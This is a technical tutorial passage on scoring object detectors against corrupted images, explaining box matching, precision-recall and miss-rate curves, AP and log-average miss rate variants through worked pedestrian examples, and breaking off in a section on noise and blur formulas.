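# Evaluating object detectors on corrupted images with threshold-dependent trade-off curves

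## What does an object detector report, and what counts as an error?

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking where each one is. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles use it to find pedestrians and other cars, and it is also used in robotics, surveillance and medical imaging. Most current detectors are neural networks that learned from images in which people had drawn a box around each object. Testers also compare a detector's output with such hand-drawn boxes, which are called the ground truth.

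A detector can fail to report an object that is there (a miss) or report one that isn't (a false alarm). The user can trade one error for the other by changing a single threshold, so an error count means little without the threshold's value.

### Boxes, classes and scores

For each image, the detector returns a list of detections. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), a survey of the field, writes each detection as (b, c, p), where b is a bounding box, c is a predicted category and p is a confidence. The box is an upright rectangle described by four numbers. Most detectors give the coordinates of two opposite corners, while the YOLO family gives the centre, width and height as fractions of the image size (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*).

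The third item, the confidence score, is a number that usually lies between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence for an object of that class. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) notes that most deep-learning detectors have poorly calibrated scores, so a score of 0.9 usually does not mean a 90% chance of being correct. However, the scores do reliably give the detector's own ranking of its boxes.

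Without post-processing, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, may place several boxes on one object, as *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) points out. Non-maximum suppression is the usual way to remove these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next remaining box. Allowing too much overlap leaves duplicates, but allowing too little can delete the box around one of two people who stand close together.

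### When does a box match an object?

No detector reproduces a hand-drawn box to the pixel, so an evaluator needs a rule for "close enough". The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they jointly cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector returns a box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right. The two boxes overlap in 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the returned box is also 12 pixels too low, the overlap drops to 30 × 88 = 2,640 pixels, the union grows to 5,360, and the IoU falls to 0.49.

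The most common convention requires an IoU above 0.5, so the first box is a correct detection and the second is an error. This convention goes back at least to the PASCAL VOC challenge, an annual competition that Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. It isn't universal, though. Padilla and colleagues work through an example with a threshold of 0.3, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, check whether the centres of the two boxes lie within a set distance instead of measuring overlap. Error counts under different rules are not comparable, even for the same detector on the same images.

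An overlap test alone would let ten boxes claim the same pedestrian. Benchmarks therefore add a matching rule, which runs separately for each class and each image:

1. Sort the detector's boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest.
2. Take the first box and find the ground-truth object with which it has the highest IoU.
3. If that IoU passes the required level and no earlier box has claimed the object, pair the two. The box is a true positive.
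4. If the IoU is too low, or an earlier box already holds the object, the box is a false positive.
5. Continue down the list. Every object that is still without a partner at the end is a false negative, which is the technical name for a miss.

Extra detections of the same object therefore count as errors. Everingham and colleagues write that the VOC challenge counted five detections of one object as one correct detection and four false ones, and left participants to filter their own output.

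Published descriptions of the rule disagree about which duplicate to count as correct, and the choice can change the error count. VOC chose the box with the highest score, as does *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a benchmark for detecting people in traffic. Padilla and colleagues instead choose the box with the highest IoU, and attribute that practice to VOC. In their worked example, three boxes with scores of 0.67, 0.38 and 0.18 fall on one object, and the 0.18 box is counted as correct because it fits best. A score threshold of 0.5 would remove all but the 0.67 box. Their rule would then count the object as a miss and the 0.67 box as a false alarm, whereas the VOC rule would count that box as correct if it passes the overlap test. Ranking by score therefore seems the better choice for evaluating a detector at a given score threshold.

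In crowds, the result can also depend on the matching rule. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, describes a version in which a box may match any object of its class that no earlier box has detected. The rule in the list above allows a match only with the object that overlaps the box most, so a box that straddles two pedestrians can fail under that rule and pass under the other.

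### From counts to rates

Write TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives over a whole test set. Four rates follow from them:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}\qquad \text{FPPI}=\frac{FP}{\text{number of images}}$$

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. False positives per image (FPPI) is the average number of wrong boxes per image. It can exceed 1, so it is not a proportion.

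Detections and errors are counted by object because a score that counted pixels would hide a missed distant pedestrian, who covers few of them. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) shows the same problem in a medical scan. An algorithm finds nearly all of the diseased volume but misses some lesions entirely, and a count by volume elements still gives a near-perfect result because the large lesions outweigh the small ones.

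The formulas don't include true negatives, which are correct judgments that no object is present. These are easy to count in image classification because each image gets one label, so an image without a dog that the classifier labels "no dog" counts as one true negative. Accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by all cases, and the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), both depend on this count.

A detector reports only the boxes it draws, and the places where it draws nothing have no obvious count. Padilla and colleagues say that an image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report. Even if corners must fall on whole pixels, an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a common size in street datasets, holds about 1.1 trillion different rectangles. If a detector earned a true negative for each rectangle it correctly left unreported, one that never reported anything would have an accuracy above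 99.9%, and one that put ten thousand false boxes on the image would have a false-positive rate of about one in a hundred million. Counting only the rectangles on a coarse grid would make the result depend mostly on the grid.

Pedestrian detection researchers could once count negatives because they cut images into windows and tested a classifier on each one. Dollár, Perona and colleagues, who introduced the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset of video from a moving vehicle, showed that these per-window measures could fail to predict performance on full images. Precision and false positives per image (FPPI) don't require a count of negatives, because precision divides by the number of reported boxes and FPPI divides by the number of images.

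### Moving the threshold

A vehicle can't act on a ranked list of possible objects, so someone has to choose a threshold, the confidence score below which the system discards boxes. According to MathWorks' software manual *Evaluate Object Detector Performance*, a threshold of about 0.9 generally leaves only the most certain boxes, with few false alarms but more misses, while a threshold of about 0.1 tends to do the reverse.

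An invented street image makes the exchange concrete. Four pedestrians are in view: one on the crossing, two on the pavement, and one who is stepping out from behind a parked van and is still half hidden. After duplicate removal the detector returns eight boxes:

- 0.96, the person on the crossing
- 0.91, the first person on the pavement
- 0.74, a figure on an advertising poster
- 0.62, the second person on the pavement
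- 0.45, a loose second box around the first person on the pavement
- 0.33, the person behind the van
- 0.21, a litter bin
- 0.12, a tree trunk

| Threshold | Boxes kept | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
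| 0.1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so recall under the score-ranked rule never falls. Precision can move either way, and here it drops, recovers and drops again. The trade-off also varies. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only a false alarm, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 finds the person behind the van but also adds one false box. At 0.5 that person counts as a miss, even though the network produced a box for them.

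Each row of the table is an operating point, the detector's pair of error rates at one threshold. Varying the threshold over its full range traces these points out as a curve. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) reports the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI, which it treats as a reasonable working condition for a real system. That is one false box in every ten images, or about one a second for a camera that takes ten images a second.

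The same threshold does not give two detectors the same operating point. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 pedestrian detectors, eleven for each of four network designs, and looked for the threshold at which each one missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. This threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design. They conclude that engineers have to set it separately for each trained detector.

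### What the errors cost a vehicle

A miss can end in a collision. Feifel and colleagues estimate that an automatic emergency brake needs about 22 metres at 30 km/h: about 12 metres to brake with a friction coefficient of 0.3, 4 metres travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing, a margin of 2 metres, and 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, the detection is correct but may be too late. Missing someone in a distant crowd on the pavement matters far less than a miss that causes a collision, but the standard counts give both the same weight.

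A false alarm can make the car brake for nothing. Ceccarelli and Montecchi treat this as a matter of reliability, the continuity of correct service, rather than safety. They also explain that a safety assessment can't ignore false alarms, because a system can achieve safety alone through high recall and low precision, with few misses and many false alarms. In the extreme case, a car would avoid hitting anyone by never moving. False boxes also differ in their effects. Feifel and colleagues argue that a second box on a real pedestrian disturbs a driving system less than a "ghost detection" on empty road. In the street image, the box on the poster is probably a worse error than the loose box.

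Confidence scores let an evaluator postpone the separate judgement of how many needless stops one avoided collision is worth. Everingham and colleagues required participants to submit these scores so that the trade-off could be assessed "without defining arbitrary costs" on each type of error.

All of this assumes that the camera produces clean images. In use, images are also corrupted, which means degraded in ways that no adversary designed, such as by blur, noise or the loss of a colour channel. Corruption can lower the score of a real pedestrian, shift a box off its object or create patterns that the network detects as a person, so both error rates can change even if the threshold stays the same.

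Suppose blur lowers the score of the person behind the van from 0.33 to 0.15 and changes nothing else. At a threshold of 0.3, that person is now a miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would recover them, but with four false alarms in the image instead of the two that were enough before the blur. If the blur removes the box altogether, no threshold can recover the person. An evaluation should therefore measure how the trade-off between misses and false alarms changes as the image degrades. It should show how many more false alarms a user must accept to keep finding the same people, and at what point accepting more stops helping.

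## How are the trade-off curves drawn and summarised?

Evaluators vary the threshold and draw the trade-off between misses and false alarms as either a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, or a miss-rate curve, which plots the miss rate against false positives per image (FPPI). General object-detection benchmarks mostly rank detectors by average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, while pedestrian benchmarks mostly summarise the miss-rate curve. Both curves come from the same sorted list of boxes, so running a detector once on clean images and once on blurred ones is enough to draw both curves for each set.

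### One pass down a sorted list

For one class and one required IoU, the procedure is:

1. Run the detector on every test image with the threshold at or near zero, so that low-scoring boxes stay in the output.
2. In each image, match boxes to objects in order of score, and mark each box true or false.
3. Put the boxes from all images into one list and sort it from the highest score to the lowest.
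4. Go down the list, adding one to the true positives or to the false positives at each box.
5. After each box, compute precision, recall, miss rate and FPPI from the running counts.

Benchmarks such as EuroCity Persons keep every box whose score is at least the threshold, so stopping at the k-th highest-scoring box is the same as setting the threshold to that box's score. Boxes with the same score should be included together because no threshold can separate them.

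Under the score-ranked rule, a box's match depends only on the boxes ranked above it. Raising the threshold removes boxes from the bottom of the list, so the remaining matches stay the same and one round of matching covers every threshold. If each object instead went to its best-fitting box, removing a box could change the remaining matches, and an evaluator would have to repeat the matching at each threshold.

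Because step 3 pools the boxes, one threshold applies to every image. If a detector scores every box lower in dark images, its correct boxes there rank below false boxes from bright images, and the pooled curve is worse than the curve for either group alone.

Testers also have to decide which labelled people count. *Pedestrian Detection*, a 2011 evaluation of sixteen detectors on the Caltech benchmark by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, marks some ground-truth boxes as "ignore": people under 20 pixels high, people cut off by the image border, ambiguous figures, and groups too dense to label one by one. A detection on an ignored region is neither a true nor a false positive, and failing to detect an ignored person is not a miss. If those labels were deleted instead, every detection there would count as a false positive. The same ignore list has to apply to the clean and corrupted versions of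 an image, or the two curves will be computed over different sets of people.

Restricting a test by size needs similar care. Suppose a test covers people at least 50 pixels tall, and the detector draws a 49-pixel box around a 51-pixel person. If all boxes under 50 pixels were discarded, that person would count as a miss. Dollár and colleagues therefore widen the range for detections by a factor of 1.25, which here keeps boxes as short as 40 pixels.

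### A worked example

Take four images that contain five pedestrians in total. On the clean images, an invented detector returns eight boxes, of which four are true.

| Clean: score | Match | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | FPPI | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | true | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | true | 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | false | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
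| 0.70 | true | 3 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | false | 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | true | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | false | 4 | 3 | 0.571 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | false | 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

The tester then blurs the four images and runs the detector again. It returns seven boxes, of which three are true.

| Blurred: score | Match | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | FPPI | Miss rate |
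|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | true | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | false | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.55 | true | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | false | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | true | 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | false | 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | false | 3 | 4 | 0.429 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

The precision-recall curve plots the precision and recall columns, and the miss-rate curve plots the last two columns. Where several rows share an FPPI, the miss-rate curve uses the one with the fewest misses. At 0.5 false positives per image, the miss rate is 0.2 on clean images and 0.4 on blurred ones. The gap is also 0.2 at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so blur makes the detector miss one more pedestrian in five at any permitted number of false alarms.

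Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. If the blur had halved every score and done nothing else, both curves would be identical to the clean ones, even though a vehicle with a fixed threshold would miss more people.

### The logarithmic axis

Pedestrian benchmarks plot the miss-rate curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, so the step from 0.01 to 0.1 false positives per image is as wide as the step from 0.1 to 1. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, values below 0.1 would fill only the first tenth of the plot. A driving system would probably have to operate in that range, since even 0.1 false positives per image can mean a false box every second.

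The logarithmic axis cannot show zero. In the example, the detector finds two people in the clean images before its first false alarm. That point lies infinitely far to the left, so the plot can only show it as a flat line that enters from the left edge at a miss rate of 0.6. The scale also distorts areas. Half the width of a plot from 0.01 to 1 covers rates below 0.1, where a detector makes at most a tenth of the false alarms it makes at the right edge. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), which colours the region under the curve by type of false positive, discusses this distortion.

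### ROC and free-response ROC curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard plot for classifiers, shows recall against the false-positive rate. In 2006, the PASCAL VOC challenge used the area under this curve to rank image classifiers, which decide only whether an image contains an object such as a car. Many entries scored above 95%, which made them hard to tell apart, and in 2007 the organisers replaced the measure with AP.

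A detector has no ROC curve in this sense, because the false-positive rate requires a count of true negatives. In older per-window tests, pedestrian-detection researchers plotted the miss rate against false positives per window. This detection error trade-off (DET) curve applies only to detectors that classify fixed windows one at a time.

The free-response ROC curve plots recall against the number of false positives per image (FPPI), which replaces the false-positive rate of an ordinary ROC curve. Radiology researchers use it to evaluate readers who may mark any number of suspected lesions on a scan, just as a detector may draw any number of boxes on an image. Plotting one minus recall instead of recall gives the miss-rate curve. These names are not used consistently. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, a benchmark for detecting people in orchards,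 call their plots of miss rate against FPPI "ROC curves". Anyone comparing two "ROC" results should therefore check the axes first.

The precision-recall curve and the miss-rate curve contain the same information if the average number of objects per image is known. Call that number ρ. A detector with recall R then makes ρR correct detections per image, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\rho R}{\rho R+FPPI}$$

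In the example, ρ is 5/4 = 1.25. At a threshold of 0.5 on the clean images, the formula gives 1.25 × 0.8 / (1.25 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.667, as in the table.

Precision therefore depends on how crowded the test images are. Suppose four empty street images are added to the clean set, and the detector makes false alarms in them at the same rate and with the same scores as before. At a threshold of 0.5, it now produces four false boxes in eight images, so FPPI is still 0.5 and the miss rate is still 0.2, but precision drops from 0.667 to 0.5. AP drops from 0.683 to 0.620, although the detector is no worse. Dollár and colleagues say they prefer the miss-rate curve for automotive work because there is typically an upper limit on acceptable false positives per image, and this limit does not depend on pedestrian density. The effect on precision and AP can be large in practice, since about half the frames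 in their dataset contain no pedestrians.

Clean and corrupted copies of the same images have the same ρ, so density cannot explain a drop in precision between them. But if the corrupted images come from a different drive, such as one through rain, the drop could be due to fewer people being on the street.

### Average precision and its interpolations

The precision-recall curve is jagged. Each false box pushes precision down, and each true box moves the curve to the right and usually up. Most definitions of AP first remove the dips by replacing the precision at recall r with the best precision available at that recall or any higher one:

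$$p_{\text{interp}}(r)=\max_{\tilde r\ge r}p(\tilde r)$$

The value is zero where the detector never reaches recall r. For the clean images, this gives a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, 0.667 up to 0.8, and 0 beyond. For the blurred images, it gives a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.2, then 0.667 up to 0.4, 0.6 up to 0.6, and 0 beyond.

The VOC challenge of 2007 averaged this interpolated precision at eleven recall levels:

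$$AP_{11}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}}p_{\text{interp}}(r)$$

On the clean images, five levels have precision 1, two have 0.75, two have 0.667 and two have 0, which gives 7.833 / 11 = 0.712. The blurred images give 5.533 / 11 = 0.503.

Eleven levels turned out to be too coarse to separate weak detectors. Consider one that finds 1% of the objects and another that finds 9%, both without a false alarm. Each has non-zero precision only at the level r = 0, so each gets 1/11, or 0.091. From 2010 the VOC organisers instead used the precision at every box in the sorted list, weighted by the rise in recall since the box before:

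$$AP_{\text{all}}=\sum_{k}(R_k-R_{k-1})\,p_{\text{interp}}(R_k)$$

This is the exact area under the interpolated curve. Those two detectors now get 0.01 and 0.09. In the worked example, recall rises by 0.2 at each true box:

- clean: 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667) = 0.683
- blurred: 0.2 × (1 + 0.667 + 0.6) = 0.453

Some definitions, such as Ceccarelli and Montecchi's, use the measured precision in the same sum instead of the interpolated precision. The two versions agree in this example because precision never rises from one true box to the next. They differ if a false box comes first. With two objects and the ranking false, true, true, the measured precisions at the true boxes are 1/2 and 2/3, and the sum is 0.583. Interpolation raises the first value to 2/3 and the sum to 0.667.

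COCO (Common Objects in Context), a benchmark that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2014, returns to fixed levels but uses 101 of them:

$$AP_{101}=\frac{1}{101}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.01,\,\dots,\,1\}}p_{\text{interp}}(r)$$

The hotcoco code, a reimplementation of COCO's evaluation, accumulates the counts and computes precision after each box. It then works up from the bottom of the list, raising any precision that is lower than one further down. For each of the 101 recall levels, it takes the precision at the first box whose recall reaches that level. In the example, this gives 0.686 for clean and 0.459 for blurred, close to the exact areas.

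| Version of AP at IoU 0.5 | Clean | Blurred | Blurred ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-point | 0.712 | 0.503 | 0.71 |
| All-point | 0.683 | 0.453 | 0.66 |
| 101-point | 0.686 | 0.459 | 0.67 |

The eleven-point figures are higher mainly because recall 0 counts as a full level, and precision is usually best there. The increase is larger for the blurred images, so with the same boxes the detector seems to retain 71% of its clean AP under the eleven-point definition and 66% under the area definition. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.core.evaluation.mean_ap* offers both in the same function, and changing the mode between "area" and "11points" is enough to switch.

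### Averaging over IoU levels

COCO's headline figure also averages over how tightly a box must fit. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, describe it as the mean of ten AP values, one for each required IoU from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05:

$$AP_{\text{COCO}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau\in\{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}}AP_{101}(\tau)$$

The result is then averaged over classes. The copy of COCO's code that comes with EasyCV, a computer-vision library, uses the same ten IoU levels and 101 recall levels by default. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, also lists limits of 1, 10 and 100 detections per image. Such a limit shortens the curve by removing the lowest-scoring boxes from images where the detector draws more boxes than the limit allows.

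When the required IoU rises, a loosely fitting box becomes a false positive and the person inside it counts as missed. Suppose all four true boxes in the clean example have an IoU of 0.72 with their pedestrians. They pass at the five levels from 0.50 to 0.70 and fail at the other five, so the COCO figure is 0.686 × 5/10 = 0.343. Now suppose a mild blur leaves every score unchanged but shifts the boxes until their IoU is 0.62. They pass at only three levels, and the figure falls to 0.206. At IoU 0.5, AP is still 0.686, and the detector finds the same four people with the same number of false alarms. A 40% drop in COCO's AP can therefore come entirely from looser boxes. These may still be accurate enough for an emergency brake, but possibly not for a system that estimates distance from the position of a person's feet.

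For pedestrians, Dollár and colleagues found that their results hardly changed with the required IoU below about 0.6 and worsened rapidly above that. They used 0.5 throughout, to measure detection rather than how well the boxes fit. The detectors dated from around 2010, and results may start to worsen at a different IoU for current networks or degraded images. Pezzementi and colleagues average over IoU levels from 0.3 to 0.7. They consider 0.3 sufficient for noticing or counting people and 0.7 precise enough for a robot that has to interact with them.

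### Log-average miss rate

Dollár and colleagues summarise the miss-rate curve by its average at nine FPPI values, spaced evenly on the logarithmic axis from 0.01 to 1. They call this the log-average miss rate, and lower is better. Later papers write out the formula, for example *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023):

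$$LAMR=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln MR(f_i)\right),\qquad f_i=10^{-2+(i-1)/4}$$

The log-average miss rate is a geometric mean, the ninth root of the product of nine miss rates. The original paper describes it only as an average of miss rates at points evenly spaced in log-space, which could be read as an ordinary mean. However, the same paper also uses "log-average" for pedestrian heights and explains there that it means the geometric mean.

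A real curve moves in steps and seldom has a point exactly at a reference value. Feifel and colleagues take the threshold with the highest FPPI that doesn't exceed the reference. Where several thresholds share that FPPI, the lowest is the sensible choice, since it has the fewest misses. If the curve ends before it reaches a reference value, Dollár and colleagues use the lowest miss rate that the detector achieved. For the worked example, the nine readings are:

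| Reference FPPI | Clean miss rate | Blurred miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.100, 0.178 | 0.6 at each | 0.8 at each |
| 0.316 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.562 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The geometric means are

$$LAMR_{\text{clean}}=(0.6^6\times0.4\times0.2^2)^{1/9}=0.449$$

$$LAMR_{\text{blurred}}=(0.8^6\times0.6\times0.4^2)^{1/9}=0.664$$

Ordinary means would be 0.489 and 0.689, which are 0.2 apart, like each pair of readings. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which doubles the number of missed people, counts for more than a rise from 0.6 to 0.8. This suits good detectors, for which halving an already low miss rate is a real achievement. However, if a detector misses nobody at one reference point, the product is zero whatever the other eight readings are. An implementation has to replace the zero reading with a small positive number,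 and that arbitrary number affects the result.

Six of the nine readings in the example come from the same point on the curve because one false box in four images already gives an FPPI of 0.25. A test set needs at least 100 images for a detector to make even one false alarm within the limit of 0.01, the first reference value. Pezzementi and colleagues count 4,025 images in the Caltech test set, so even there the left end of the curve depends on only about 40 false boxes.

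Published definitions also vary in the number of points averaged. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* uses the nine Caltech values, but *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, specifies eleven points over the same range. With eleven points and a geometric mean, the clean figure in the example would be 0.456 instead of 0.449. This difference is small compared with the effect of the blur, but differences of this size can change how detectors rank.

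Some papers reverse the scale so that higher values are better. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) defines accuracy as one minus the log-average miss rate and reports 0.551 on the clean images and 0.336 on the blurred ones. The same blur is therefore a 39% loss of accuracy or a 48% rise in the miss rate, so relative changes in the two measures should not appear in the same table.

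### Partial area over a permitted range

A tester who knows how many false alarms a system can tolerate may not want the rest of the curve in the average. The partial area covers only the permitted range. For the free-response curve between a and b false positives per image, divided by the width of the range so that a perfect detector gets 1, it is

$$A(a,b)=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b R(f)\,df$$

where R(f) is the highest recall that the detector reaches with at most f false positives per image. In the example, the clean recall is 0.4 from 0 to 0.25, 0.6 from 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.8 after that.

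| Permitted range of FPPI | Clean | Blurred | Blurred ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The loss is 0.2 in every row, but as a share of clean performance it grows from 31% to 50% as the limit becomes stricter. A tester could make the blur look mild by allowing many false alarms, so testers should choose the range to suit the application before they look at the curves.

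Pezzementi and colleagues average the detection rate over nine FPPI values from 0.001 to 0.1, a tenth of the Caltech values. Their cameras take 7.5 images a second, so the range runs from about one false alarm every two minutes to roughly one a second, which they consider reasonable for an automated vehicle that filters its detections further. At the same frame rate, the Caltech range would run from one false alarm every 13 seconds to more than seven a second.

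An evaluator can also leave out part of the precision-recall curve. Ceccarelli and Montecchi omit the parts where recall or precision is below 0.1, following the nuScenes driving benchmark. They do this to limit noise. The cutoff doesn't represent a false-alarm limit that a vehicle could use, because a precision of 0.1 still allows nine false boxes for each correct one.

### What each summary weights

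All-point AP is the mean, over all objects, of the interpolated precision at the point where the detector finds each one, counting zero for any object it never finds. In the clean case, the five objects contribute 1, 1, 0.75, 0.667 and 0, so AP is 0.683. AP therefore cannot exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches, which the blur lowers from 0.8 to 0.6. The VOC organisers wanted this limit so that a method that finds only side views of cars, however precisely, cannot score well.

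AP therefore includes parts of the curve that a vehicle would never use. Suppose a detector raises its recall from 0.7 to 0.8 at a precision of 0.3, in images with 1.25 pedestrians each. AP goes up by about 0.03, but the log-average miss rate does not change, because the detector now makes 2.3 false positives per image, more than twice the upper end of the Caltech range.

The log-average miss rate depends mostly on the top of the list. Five of its nine reference values are at or below 0.1 false positives per image, and Dollár and colleagues note that it usually comes out close to the miss rate at 0.1, while being more stable. Two changes to the clean example show the difference:

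| Change to the clean detections | All-point AP | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.449 |
| The true box at 0.50 disappears | 0.550 | 0.524 |
| A false box appears at 0.97 | 0.501 | 0.714 |

The confident false box lowers AP about 1.4 times as much as the lost pedestrian does. It raises the log-average miss rate about 3.5 times as much, because any threshold low enough to detect a pedestrian now also admits the false box.

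A single box has an exaggerated effect in a set of four images, but a recurring fault can have a similarly large effect in a large test set. For example, a detector that finds 70% of pedestrians with no false alarms, again with 1.25 pedestrians per image, has an AP of 0.70 and a log-average miss rate of 0.30. Suppose image noise then adds one false box in every fifty images, which is one every five seconds at ten images a second, and these boxes score above all the true ones. AP falls only to 0.68, since 2 of the roughly 90 boxes in every hundred images are false, which hardly affects precision. The log-average miss rate rises to 0.39, because at the two lowest reference values a threshold high enough to exclude the false boxes also excludes every pedestrian.

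Neither summary shows where on the curve a loss occurred, so the curve has to accompany the number. In the orchard tests of Pezzementi and colleagues, NVIDIA's DetectNet had an average detection rate of 9.0%, against 44.2% for the next-weakest method. The curves showed that lowering its threshold past a certain point added false alarms without reducing the miss rate. From the average alone, a reader could not distinguish this from poor ranking of its boxes, in which case a lower threshold would recover many of the people.

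## How are blur, noise and channel loss applied to test images?

Most corruption tests compute degraded images from clean ones. This doesn't move the people in the picture, so the same hand-drawn boxes work for both versions.

The standard set of operations comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) with ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the validation images from the ImageNet recognition challenge. It has fifteen corruptions in four groups, each at five levels of severity:

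- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C also includes one extra corruption for each group, and later detection benchmarks often use all nineteen corruptions. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage.

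In the formulas below, x is the clean value of one colour channel at one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and x′ is the corrupted value. The software clips any result outside that range.

### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value:

$$x'=x+n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

With σ = 0.08, the typical error is about 20 on the usual 0–255 scale. This kind of noise can appear in low light.

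Shot noise arises because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel at full brightness collects λ photons on average, then

$$x'=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x)$$

The noise's standard deviation is √(x/λ), so it depends on the pixel's brightness x. For λ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.10 for a white pixel, a tenth of the pixel's value, and 0.02 for a dark pixel at x = 0.04, half of its value. A dark coat on a pedestrian therefore loses more detail, relative to its brightness, than a white van.

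Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and replaces a share p with 0 or 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich call it a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and say that bit errors can cause it. It is applied to each colour channel separately, so it produces coloured dots and affects a larger share of pixels than p. At p = 0.05, about 14% of pixels have at least one wrong value.

### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, an operation called convolution:

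$$x'(u,v)=\sum_{i,j}k(i,j)\,x(u-i,\,v-j),\qquad \sum_{i,j}k(i,j)=1$$

The table of weights k is the kernel, and its shape determines the type of blur. A Gaussian kernel has weights proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/2s²), so they decrease smoothly with distance from the centre. A defocus kernel is a disc of equal weights, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc. The simplest motion kernel is a line of equal weights along the direction of movement.

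Suppose a distant pedestrian's leg is 3 pixels wide and 100 grey levels darker than the road. A horizontal motion blur 12 pixels long mixes at most 3 pixels of leg with 9 of road, so the leg ends up at most 25 levels darker than the road. A vertical blur of the same length changes little except at the ends of the leg. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels that turns at 20 degrees a second smears the image by about 3.5 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure. A 12-pixel smear would need an exposure of about 34 milliseconds, which is more likely at night.

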